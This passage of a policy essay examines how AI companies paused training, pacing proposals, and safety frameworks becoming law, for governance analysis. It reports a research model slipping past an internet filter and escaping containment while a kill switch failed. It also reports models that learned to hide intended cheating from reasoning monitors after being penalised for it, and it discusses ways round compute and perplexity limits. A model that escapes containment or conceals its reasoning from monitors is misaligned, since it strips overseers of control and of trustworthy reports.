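AI companies have also not given any common body the power to inspect them. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic only because the company invited them. INPO can send one utility's engineers into another's plant partly because the two have rarely competed for customers, whereas an OpenAI engineer could learn a lot of commercially valuable information by visiting Google DeepMind. The Oil Spill Commission heard a similar worry about drilling technology. AI companies would probably need inspectors who work for none of them. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors, who could do this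 work, but chief executives will have to explain why a rival's grade is better only if the auditors all use the same scale.

A bad grade would also need consequences. No insurer can stop an AI company from training a model by withdrawing its cover, and rivals who agreed on a penalty could face an antitrust lawsuit. Competition law similarly limited what the chemical association could do to its members. King and Lenox suggest that informed outsiders should impose the sanctions. The NRC can do this in nuclear power because reactors need its licence to run, but American AI laboratories need no licence to train a model.

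The body that polices an industry should not also lobby for it. The Oil Spill Commission rejected the American Petroleum Institute for this role because the institute had a record of opposing safety regulation, while INPO does not lobby at all. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could easily stay out of lobbying too, and it would be more credible if it were separate from their trade association, the Frontier Model Forum.

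Even a faithful copy of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) might do little to slow AI research. INPO helps utilities run reactors they want to run, and better containment or security could similarly help AI companies. Asking a company to delay a profitable model is more like asking a utility to close a plant. Only INPO's lowest grade, a 5, leads to a shutdown, and as of the Oil Spill Commission's 2011 report, no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

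## What researchers' appeals and company pauses have stopped

AI companies have several times held back a model or stopped a training run without a regulator requiring it. Researchers have also publicly asked them to stop, with less success. Both kinds of restraint date back to models that are tiny by today's standards.

### GPT-2 and the 2023 letter

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write a plausible continuation of almost any text. It published a version with about 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

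OpenAI could delay only the release of its own copy. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, dropped his plan to publish a replica after OpenAI staff and others persuaded him that it would undermine a useful norm. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a replica of the full model in August and estimated that training one cost about $50,000. OpenAI's caution therefore kept such a model from the public for about six months.

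Withholding GPT-2 did not slow the research. In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The company sold access to GPT-3 without publishing the model itself. It thus kept withholding models after the worry about GPT-2 had passed, although by then it also had a commercial reason, because it needed revenue.

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and governments were to impose it if the developers did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

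No leading developer announced such a pause, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail and did not present the company's schedule as a response to it. Musk launched his own AI company in July, and Google released Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, in December.

The 2023 letter had some of the features that helped the biologists of 1974, such as a stated end and a named class of work. But nobody had agreed how to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4", and nobody was in a position to check. Few of the letter's signatories decided what a leading AI company trained, whereas Paul Berg's co-signatories included people who did the experiments they asked colleagues to postpone.

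Dario Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time. In his September 2026 essay, he asks what anyone would have done with the extra months, since the models of 2023 could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good objection to a pause meant for alignment research. It is weaker against the letter's proposal that developers also use the time to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit, because they could have done that without a more capable model to study.

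### The statement of July 2026

The next large appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the smaller company Thinking Machines. It had 1,134 signatures when it became public on 28 July, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

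The signatories ask only that the US government back an international effort to build technical and governance tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to pause or slow down now, demand anything of their own employers, or promise to refuse any work.

Their reasoning starts from the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Governments, companies and the public might then need more time to improve security and strengthen oversight. But every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and there are not yet tools for slowing everyone down together. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

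John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. He also hoped that laboratories would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

Anyone who takes up that suggestion has to decide what to slow. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define "pacing" as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build systems above a specified capability level. More than three months after the statement, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what the word meant in practice. He warned that if nobody worked out the mechanisms, politicians would choose a flawed one.

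Laboratories have since offered two proposals. One, from Amodei, is a waiting period during which a company could not use a new frontier model to improve later ones. He wants the law to set the period at 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches some concrete milestone. One of his measures is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. It equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. A model that gave each of those words a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

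Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, welcome the idea but list several ways round it. A company could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give some real words a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Developers could also keep improving existing models through further training. They would also keep discovering better algorithms that they were not yet allowed to use at full scale, so capabilities could jump if the limit lapsed or somebody broke it. Pachocki acknowledged some of the difficulties, including how to compare laboratories. His proposal does not say who would judge whether a company had kept to the limit.

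### What the companies held back in 2026

Four acts of restraint by individual companies stand out, and following them requires two terms. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning is a later stage, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Company and date | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | What rivals did |
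|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations used it to secure their software | A leap in hacking ability | By July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased system |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Other work, and existing products | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that its next model, Astra, might be a critical cybersecurity risk | Anthropic proposed a slower pace in September, but without a halt to training |
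| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Anthropic's research ran at about twice its earlier pace in October, by METR's estimate |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks; general release of new frontier models | Smaller-scale research; sale of current models | A higher standard of security and alignment; better filters against misuse | OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, and Pachocki proposed common limits |

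The first restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, on general release, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The research group Epoch AI later found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though it was unclear how much better it was at finding them in practice. Anthropic therefore had at least some real reason for caution. Like OpenAI in 2019, it restricted release while continuing development, but it used the delay to let defenders repair their software first.

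OpenAI's pauses went further because they affected training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes plans to secure its research environments, monitor its models' written reasoning more widely and advance alignment research.

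About a month later, a research model escaped a restricted training environment anyway. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the model found a gap in the filter meant to stop it from looking up internet addresses, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days.

Along with its delay in November, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to work such as alignment, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

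Each of these acts was short and left most research running, so none required a company to give up its competitive position. They therefore do little to refute the claim that no company can slow down alone. In his November essay, Amodei still rejects a full stop, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

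### From six weeks to two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimated how much time Anthropic's training delay would buy. Its median answer, which Lifland published the day after the announcement, is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The reason lies in what the company did not stop:

1. The forecasters use a model of how AI speeds up research on better AI. It gives a range of dates on which dangerous capabilities might arrive if nobody delays anything.
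2. They then start one pretraining run six weeks later, and assume that other research and development continues.
3. During those weeks, researchers can still use the best model they already have. In the project's model, such a system is only slightly behind the new one, so research loses little speed.
4. Researchers also keep finding better algorithms and improving existing models. When the delayed run begins, it can use what they have learned, which recovers some of the lost time.
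5. The forecasters compare the arrival dates with and without the delay. The median difference is two to three days.

A rough calculation helps show why the answer is so small. If the new model would have made research 6% faster than the old one does, researchers who went without it for 42 days would lose 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. This is much simpler than the project's model, but it shows that a long delay to one input can delay the result only slightly.

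The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that research continues at nearly full speed. If existing models were close to the limit of what further training can achieve, lacking the new one would slow researchers more and the delay would be longer. The delay would also be longer if every later generation of models slipped by six weeks too. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. But if a rival would have reached the dangerous capabilities first, Anthropic's delay would not postpone them at all.

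Amodei and the forecasters may both be right about the six weeks. A company can lose a large part of its commercial lead by releasing a product six weeks late, even if its research has barely slowed. The delay also gives Anthropic time to protect the new model from theft and improve its alignment, and the estimate doesn't include the value of that work.

The same forecasters think other measures would buy much more time:

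| Measure | Median or rough estimate of the delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days |
| A 14-day wait before each new model can help with AI research | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can automate nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60- to 90-day wait of the same kind | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |
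| A 15% cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year |

A waiting period works better than a single late start because it applies to each new model and interrupts the use of each model to help build the next. But the figure for 14 days depends on the wait staying in force throughout the period of rapid progress, and Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed it would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

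Gould and Bostock ran the project's model themselves for *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. This checks the arithmetic but is not independent evidence that the model is right. They point out that Amodei had hoped to gain "even an extra year or two", which neither version of his waiting period would provide.

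The one-year estimate comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes moving computing power from capabilities research to customers and safety work. In its example, a company cuts the share of computing power it uses for capabilities research from 64% to 19%. No company has offered to do anything like this. So far, companies have chosen steps that require little sacrifice, as the July signatories would have expected.

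### Why the companies stopped

Incidents explain OpenAI's pauses best, and no other cause fits the timing as closely. The company gave the Hugging Face break-in as one of its two reasons for pausing in August, and the September pause began the day its research model escaped. A company that has just lost control of a model also has a selfish reason to stop, because a second accident could damage its reputation far more and expose it to lawsuits.

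Amodei said that Anthropic's November delay did not follow any incident or credible concern about one, and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). But his September essay cites the Hugging Face incident, an accident that was not Anthropic's, as one of two things that convinced him to call for a slower pace. The other was that AI had started to speed up AI development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the whole internet, and he urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

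Pressure from employees is harder to separate from the views of their managers. The July statement came three weeks before OpenAI's first pause, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, a few days before Amodei's first essay. Martin adds that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed Coxon's warning. Yet the most senior signatories of the July statement can stop a training run themselves, and they were partly telling the government and one another what they already wanted. Employees probably made it easier for executives to speak about slowing down, but there is no good evidence that they caused any particular pause.

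If the companies share a norm, they should copy one another's practices. Amodei's idea of a race to the top relies on such copying. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that Anthropic races to build superintelligence in order to lead the race on safety, and so draws others into both races.

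In 2026, companies were quicker to echo one another's statements than to copy one another's pauses. Leaders of the other three top companies agreed with Amodei's September essay within 24 hours, according to Martin. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes OpenAI repeating the call for guardrails in November. But Anthropic's September plan did not match OpenAI's halt in August. The norm so far seems to be that a responsible company supports a slower pace and stops after its own accident, but does not have to stop because a rival has.

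Fear of regulation may have mattered less than the hope of shaping it. Amodei asks for a law that would let the government block dangerous training runs as well as releases, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A company that only wanted to keep regulators away would be unlikely to ask for this. He presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards this law, and they could also give the company more influence over its wording. The 14-day wait Anthropic accepted is much shorter than the one he wants the law to impose on everyone.

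Commercial motives could encourage or discourage a pause. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, and eleven days later it announced that its next model would be late. The shares rose by about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, who cites Reuters. But in September, AI stocks had fallen after company leaders called for a slowdown. Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for the delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. A reputation for safety may also attract customers and staff.

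In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares when Amodei called for others to slow down. A leading company has an interest in a general slowdown that preserves its lead. This argument is stronger against the September appeal than against the November delay, which slowed the leader without binding its rivals. A simple commercial motive does not explain OpenAI's conduct either, since Altman said safety concerns would delay his company's sale of shares.

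A more suspicious explanation is that Anthropic gave up nothing. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent November and December on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone at the company would surely report such a deception. The announcement alone cannot settle the question, but the transfer of more than 100 staff counts against the suspicion, since a company would not need to move them during an ordinary break between training runs.

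### What short pauses can prepare

Short pauses may be useful as practice as well as for the delay itself, because companies that have never paused may not know how. A joint pause would require them to define which runs must end, shut those runs down safely, protect the models in the meantime and decide when to resume. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly for this reason. Schulman reasoned similarly in hoping that laboratories would design mechanisms before the government became involved.

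OpenAI's record offers some support. After its two pauses, the company cut off internet access during frontier training, Campbell reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out its safeguards for each stage from research to public release. A training job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, and a central system can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI apparently had no working off switch in September, and a company needs one to honour an agreement to stop.

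But the company learned this by failing twice. Its August plans did not prevent the September escape, so a pause does not guarantee that a company will fix the right thing. The procedures also mainly contain a model while research continues, so OpenAI could contain its models perfectly and still refuse to slow down when a rival did.

Outsiders could not verify most of the pauses of 2026. Amodei wants every frontier company to admit evaluators like those now at Anthropic, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could confirm, for example, whether Anthropic had run any large pretraining job between November and January. Larsen and Dean would go further and have every company regularly disclose how it divides its computing power, with an independent auditor checking the figures.

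Companies could also practise the wrong thing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises schemes in which a company must persuade auditors that a model is safe before using it. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Since nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, he expects companies under pressure to carry on with "a stamp of approval". A company that repeatedly pauses, declares itself satisfied and resumes could give the public the same false comfort.

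Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic would therefore be judging its own progress. In a joint pause, that would not be enough for its rivals, who would want to know in advance what each laboratory had to achieve before it could start again.

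## How company safety frameworks spread and became law

In 2023 AI companies began to publish safety frameworks, in which they state in advance which model abilities would require which precautions and, sometimes, when they would halt. Since January 2026 California law has required the largest developers to publish and follow a framework. Few other AI safety practices have moved so far from voluntary habit towards law, so frameworks are a good test of the claim that informal practices help bring about formal institutions.

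### What a framework contains

Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them. Most are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The frameworks usually also explain how the company will test for these abilities, protect the model's weights from theft and limit what users can do.

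OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. The company applied the Critical level for the first time in 2026, to its model Astra:

1. OpenAI defines the ability. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.
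2. The framework attaches a duty to each level. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, since it could do damage before any customer had used it.
3. OpenAI tests the model. In August it thought that Astra might be Critical. After more evaluations it concluded on 1 September that Astra was, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.
4. The company strengthens its safeguards. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

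After Astra crossed the threshold, OpenAI could still develop and release it, but under different terms. The framework would have required a halt only if OpenAI judged the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that August, as the model approached the threshold.

All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models and explain how the company may change the framework. Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

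### From one company to Seoul

METR introduced the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Governments encouraged the frameworks early on. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies.

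At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments therefore copied even the most demanding part of the early frameworks, but they carried no penalties and let each company set its own thresholds.

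Companies followed one another closely in setting thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such a weapon. OpenAI referred to a "novice" with basic relevant training, and G42, an Emirati company, referred to someone with only introductory experience of biology. But OpenAI compared the model's help with that of tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind asked how much expected harm the model would add to a world without generative AI. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold without crossing another's. Cohere and Nvidia moved further from the original approach, giving more attention to harms in particular uses, such as insecure code or unlawful discrimination.

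The Seoul commitments set a deadline of February 2025 for companies to publish a framework. By December, twelve of the twenty companies had published one. Elon Musk's company xAI produced a draft in time, missed its own May deadline for a final version, and published it in August.

### California and the European Union

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The law also protects some whistleblowers.

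In California, a company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law sets no risk threshold of its own and does not require developers to promise a halt. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, because breaking a promise can lead to a penalty only if the promise is still in the framework.

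The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable models, and following the code is one way for developers to show that they have met those duties. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the company's model has not yet reached. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, which preserves much of the Seoul promise to halt. The company makes that judgement first, but a European regulator can question it.

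Lawmakers adopted the companies' concern with loss of control as well as the format of their frameworks. Google DeepMind and others had promised to test for abilities that could help a model undermine human control. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points out that SB 53 and the EU code both address loss of control, but it found no agreed definition of the term. The EU code does not necessarily treat a loss of control as irreversible, while the International AI Safety Report assumes that there is no clear way back. Two regulators could therefore disagree about whether an escaped model counts as a loss of control.

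### The White House Accord

American federal policy took a less direct route. Donald Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. On 2 June 2026, he signed an order creating a voluntary review of frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes this as a full circle.

Officials discussed the rules for this review with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but did not publish them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fears that Washington was quietly deciding who would get a head start. In September, a group of advocates asked the president to release the text (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Secrecy also makes it harder for a practice to spread, because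 a small laboratory cannot copy rules it has not seen.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems
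- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Under the December timetable, the companies have until the end of the year to hire the auditors and form the internal teams, and until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their controls. The companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

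The Accord gives the auditor a firmer role than most frameworks did. All twelve frameworks that METR compared had some provision for accountability, but often this was only an intention to explore outside oversight. But none of the four layers sets a capability threshold or a condition for halting. An auditor could therefore find that every control on a model worked as intended, even if the company had broken the Seoul promise by building it.

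| Step | What it copied | What became binding | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company frameworks, 2023–24 | METR's idea of linking thresholds to safeguards | Nothing | An outside judge |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Thresholds, safeguards and the promise to halt | Nothing | Common thresholds; penalties |
| EU code, July 2025 | Thresholds, tests, safeguards and a decision on whether to proceed | The AI Act's duties, which the code helps companies to meet | Common thresholds |
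| SB 53, September 2025 | Published frameworks with thresholds | Publishing a framework and following it | A duty to halt |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and outside checks | Nothing in law | Thresholds; conditions for halting |

### Whether companies kept their promises

In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues scored sixteen companies on an earlier set of promises, made to the Biden White House from July 2023 onwards. They turned the promises into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. The average score was a little above half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

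Under this method, a company gets no credit for anything it does privately. That probably matters most for security, where companies have good reasons to keep the details private. The low scores are better evidence that outsiders cannot confirm whether the companies kept their promises than that the companies broke them.

Later that year, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria they drew up from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Few frameworks put a number on how much risk the company would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. This is compatible with METR's count of eight frameworks with halting conditions, because a company can say that it would halt in some circumstances without saying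 exactly which.

These scores measure how much the companies had promised, so a company could follow a weak framework perfectly and still score low. Both studies also predate the 2026 incidents and most of the time SB 53 has been in force.

Some companies have loosened their promises. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a stricter security standard to cover fewer threats from insiders, shortly before activating it for a new model.

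The clearest case came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version dropped the company's commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic now thinks some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. The new version also turned a demanding security standard into a recommendation for the whole industry, though it did not weaken any existing safeguard.

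Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Advocates of enforcement had predicted something close to this. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was giving up hard commitments in favour of arguments it found reasonable. He still preferred that Anthropic drop its commitments openly rather than break them silently.

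The new version also introduced the Risk Reports that METR later reviewed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, has sections on how outsiders review them. Outsiders can therefore see more of Anthropic's reasoning than before, but Anthropic has promised less about what it will do. It delayed pretraining in November, which shows that a company may hold back without having promised to, but rivals could not have predicted this.

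Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company still has the people to apply its framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI replied that the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The Accord's auditors could settle a dispute like this quickly if companies let them see staff lists.

### A norm with no law behind it

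Developers also share a technical norm, which no legislature has adopted, against rewarding or punishing a model during training for the reasoning it writes out. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and staff or other AI systems can read it for signs of misconduct. A model penalized for writing about cheating may stop writing about it and continue to cheat.

The norm grew out of an experiment that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described in March 2025. They had penalised a model for showing an intention to cheat on programming tasks, and it learned to hide the intention while still cheating at a high rate. They advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning. In July, more than 40 researchers from universities, institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published a paper that called readable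 reasoning a valuable but fragile opportunity for safety. Leading developers have since said that they avoid training that puts such pressure on a model's reasoning.

In October 2026 Google disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that it had accidentally broken the norm against penalizing a model's written reasoning. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached this reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts less openly but took more of them without saying so. Google cited the episode as an example of why it avoids such penalties.

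This norm has several advantages over a promise to halt. A developer can say exactly what would breach it, and following it requires little sacrifice. Developers also benefit from following it because they want to know why their own models misbehave, so they have much less reason to cheat than a company that has promised to delay a valuable product. The accident at Google suggests that mistakes are a more immediate danger than deliberate breaches, and a developer can reduce them by checking its training code.

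But probably nobody outside Google would have found the error. The incentive could also change if a developer discovered that training on the reasoning made models much more capable. The norm would then face the same competitive pressure as Anthropic's promise to pause, with no law to support it.

### Did the practice produce the law?

This sequence fits the claim that practice comes first. METR proposed frameworks, a few companies adopted them, twenty promised to do so, and California and the EU then wrote similar requirements. In Adler's terms, lawmakers selected a routine that organisations already had. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, saying the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other developers already did.

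A rival explanation is that companies adopted frameworks to avoid stricter laws. That threat existed from the beginning, since the EU was negotiating its AI Act when Anthropic published its first framework. In 2024 OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed it, and SB 53, which passed a year later, required much less.

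Companies have continued to propose rules while legislators decide which to adopt. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on 2 June 2026, the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders and two representatives were circulating a draft bill (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks for "harmonized frameworks" for transparency and accountability. Harmonizing could mean raising every state to a high standard or replacing strict state laws with a weak federal one. A White House proposal would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026), but Congress has not enacted it.

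Two jurisdictions made parts of the practice binding, so if the companies hoped to avoid law altogether, they failed. They may have had more success in keeping the law mild. Just after a strict bill was vetoed, a legislature was able to pass one that mostly required companies to keep doing what they said they already did. This supports both the claim that practice prepares the way for institutions and the Bennett School's warning that early practice becomes the baseline for later proposals. The two explanations are compatible, since a company can sincerely adopt a useful practice and also hope that lawmakers will demand nothing more.

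Another rival explanation is that accidents drove the law. This fits the Accord much better than SB 53 or the EU code, which accidents cannot explain because both came a year before AI models broke into outside companies' systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents the Accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The Accord's clause about models that hack other systems also matches the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed in the preceding months.

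But the accidents produced another voluntary agreement, the Accord. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the United States as sticking to self-regulation. The Accord allows that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accidents probably explain when the companies signed and why the Accord covers hacking, but most of its other measures had precedents in company frameworks. Chemical companies had likewise responded to a disaster with a voluntary programme, Responsible Care.

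Accidents can also lead to new practices that lawmakers might later use. In September 2026, after failures of its own, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this. Such a rule would apply to research inside the company, which most earlier steps covered only weakly.

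The comparison across all five steps supports a narrower claim than advocates of shared practice make. Lawmakers copied the parts of the frameworks that commit companies to informing outsiders about what they are doing. They were much less willing to adopt the promise to stop. The EU code came closest, but it still leaves the first decision about whether to stop to the developer.

### Hassabis's route from voluntary to compulsory

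Demis Hassabis proposed a way to make the transition deliberate while he was still Google DeepMind's chief executive. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) dates his essay to 14 July. Hugging Face announced its break-in two days later, so the incident did not prompt the proposal.

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, wants the United States to set up a standards body under federal oversight. His model is FINRA, the organisation through which American securities brokers regulate themselves. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The plan has two stages:

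1. The body chooses benchmarks that define a frontier model. Developers whose models qualify voluntarily submit them for review up to 30 days before release. The tests cover dangerous capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biology, and might also look for deception and attempts to get round safeguards.
2. Once the tests have proved effective and robust, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the American market, whichever country it comes from.

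The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own in secret, so that companies could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

A voluntary stage would let testers find mistakes in the tests before a failed test could keep a product off the market. It would also give companies time to influence the standard. Hassabis does not say who would decide when the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If the companies that pay for the body had a large say in that decision, they could keep finding reasons to wait. Setting a date for compulsory testing in the original statute would reduce that risk, but it might force the government to rely on tests that still missed dangerous abilities.

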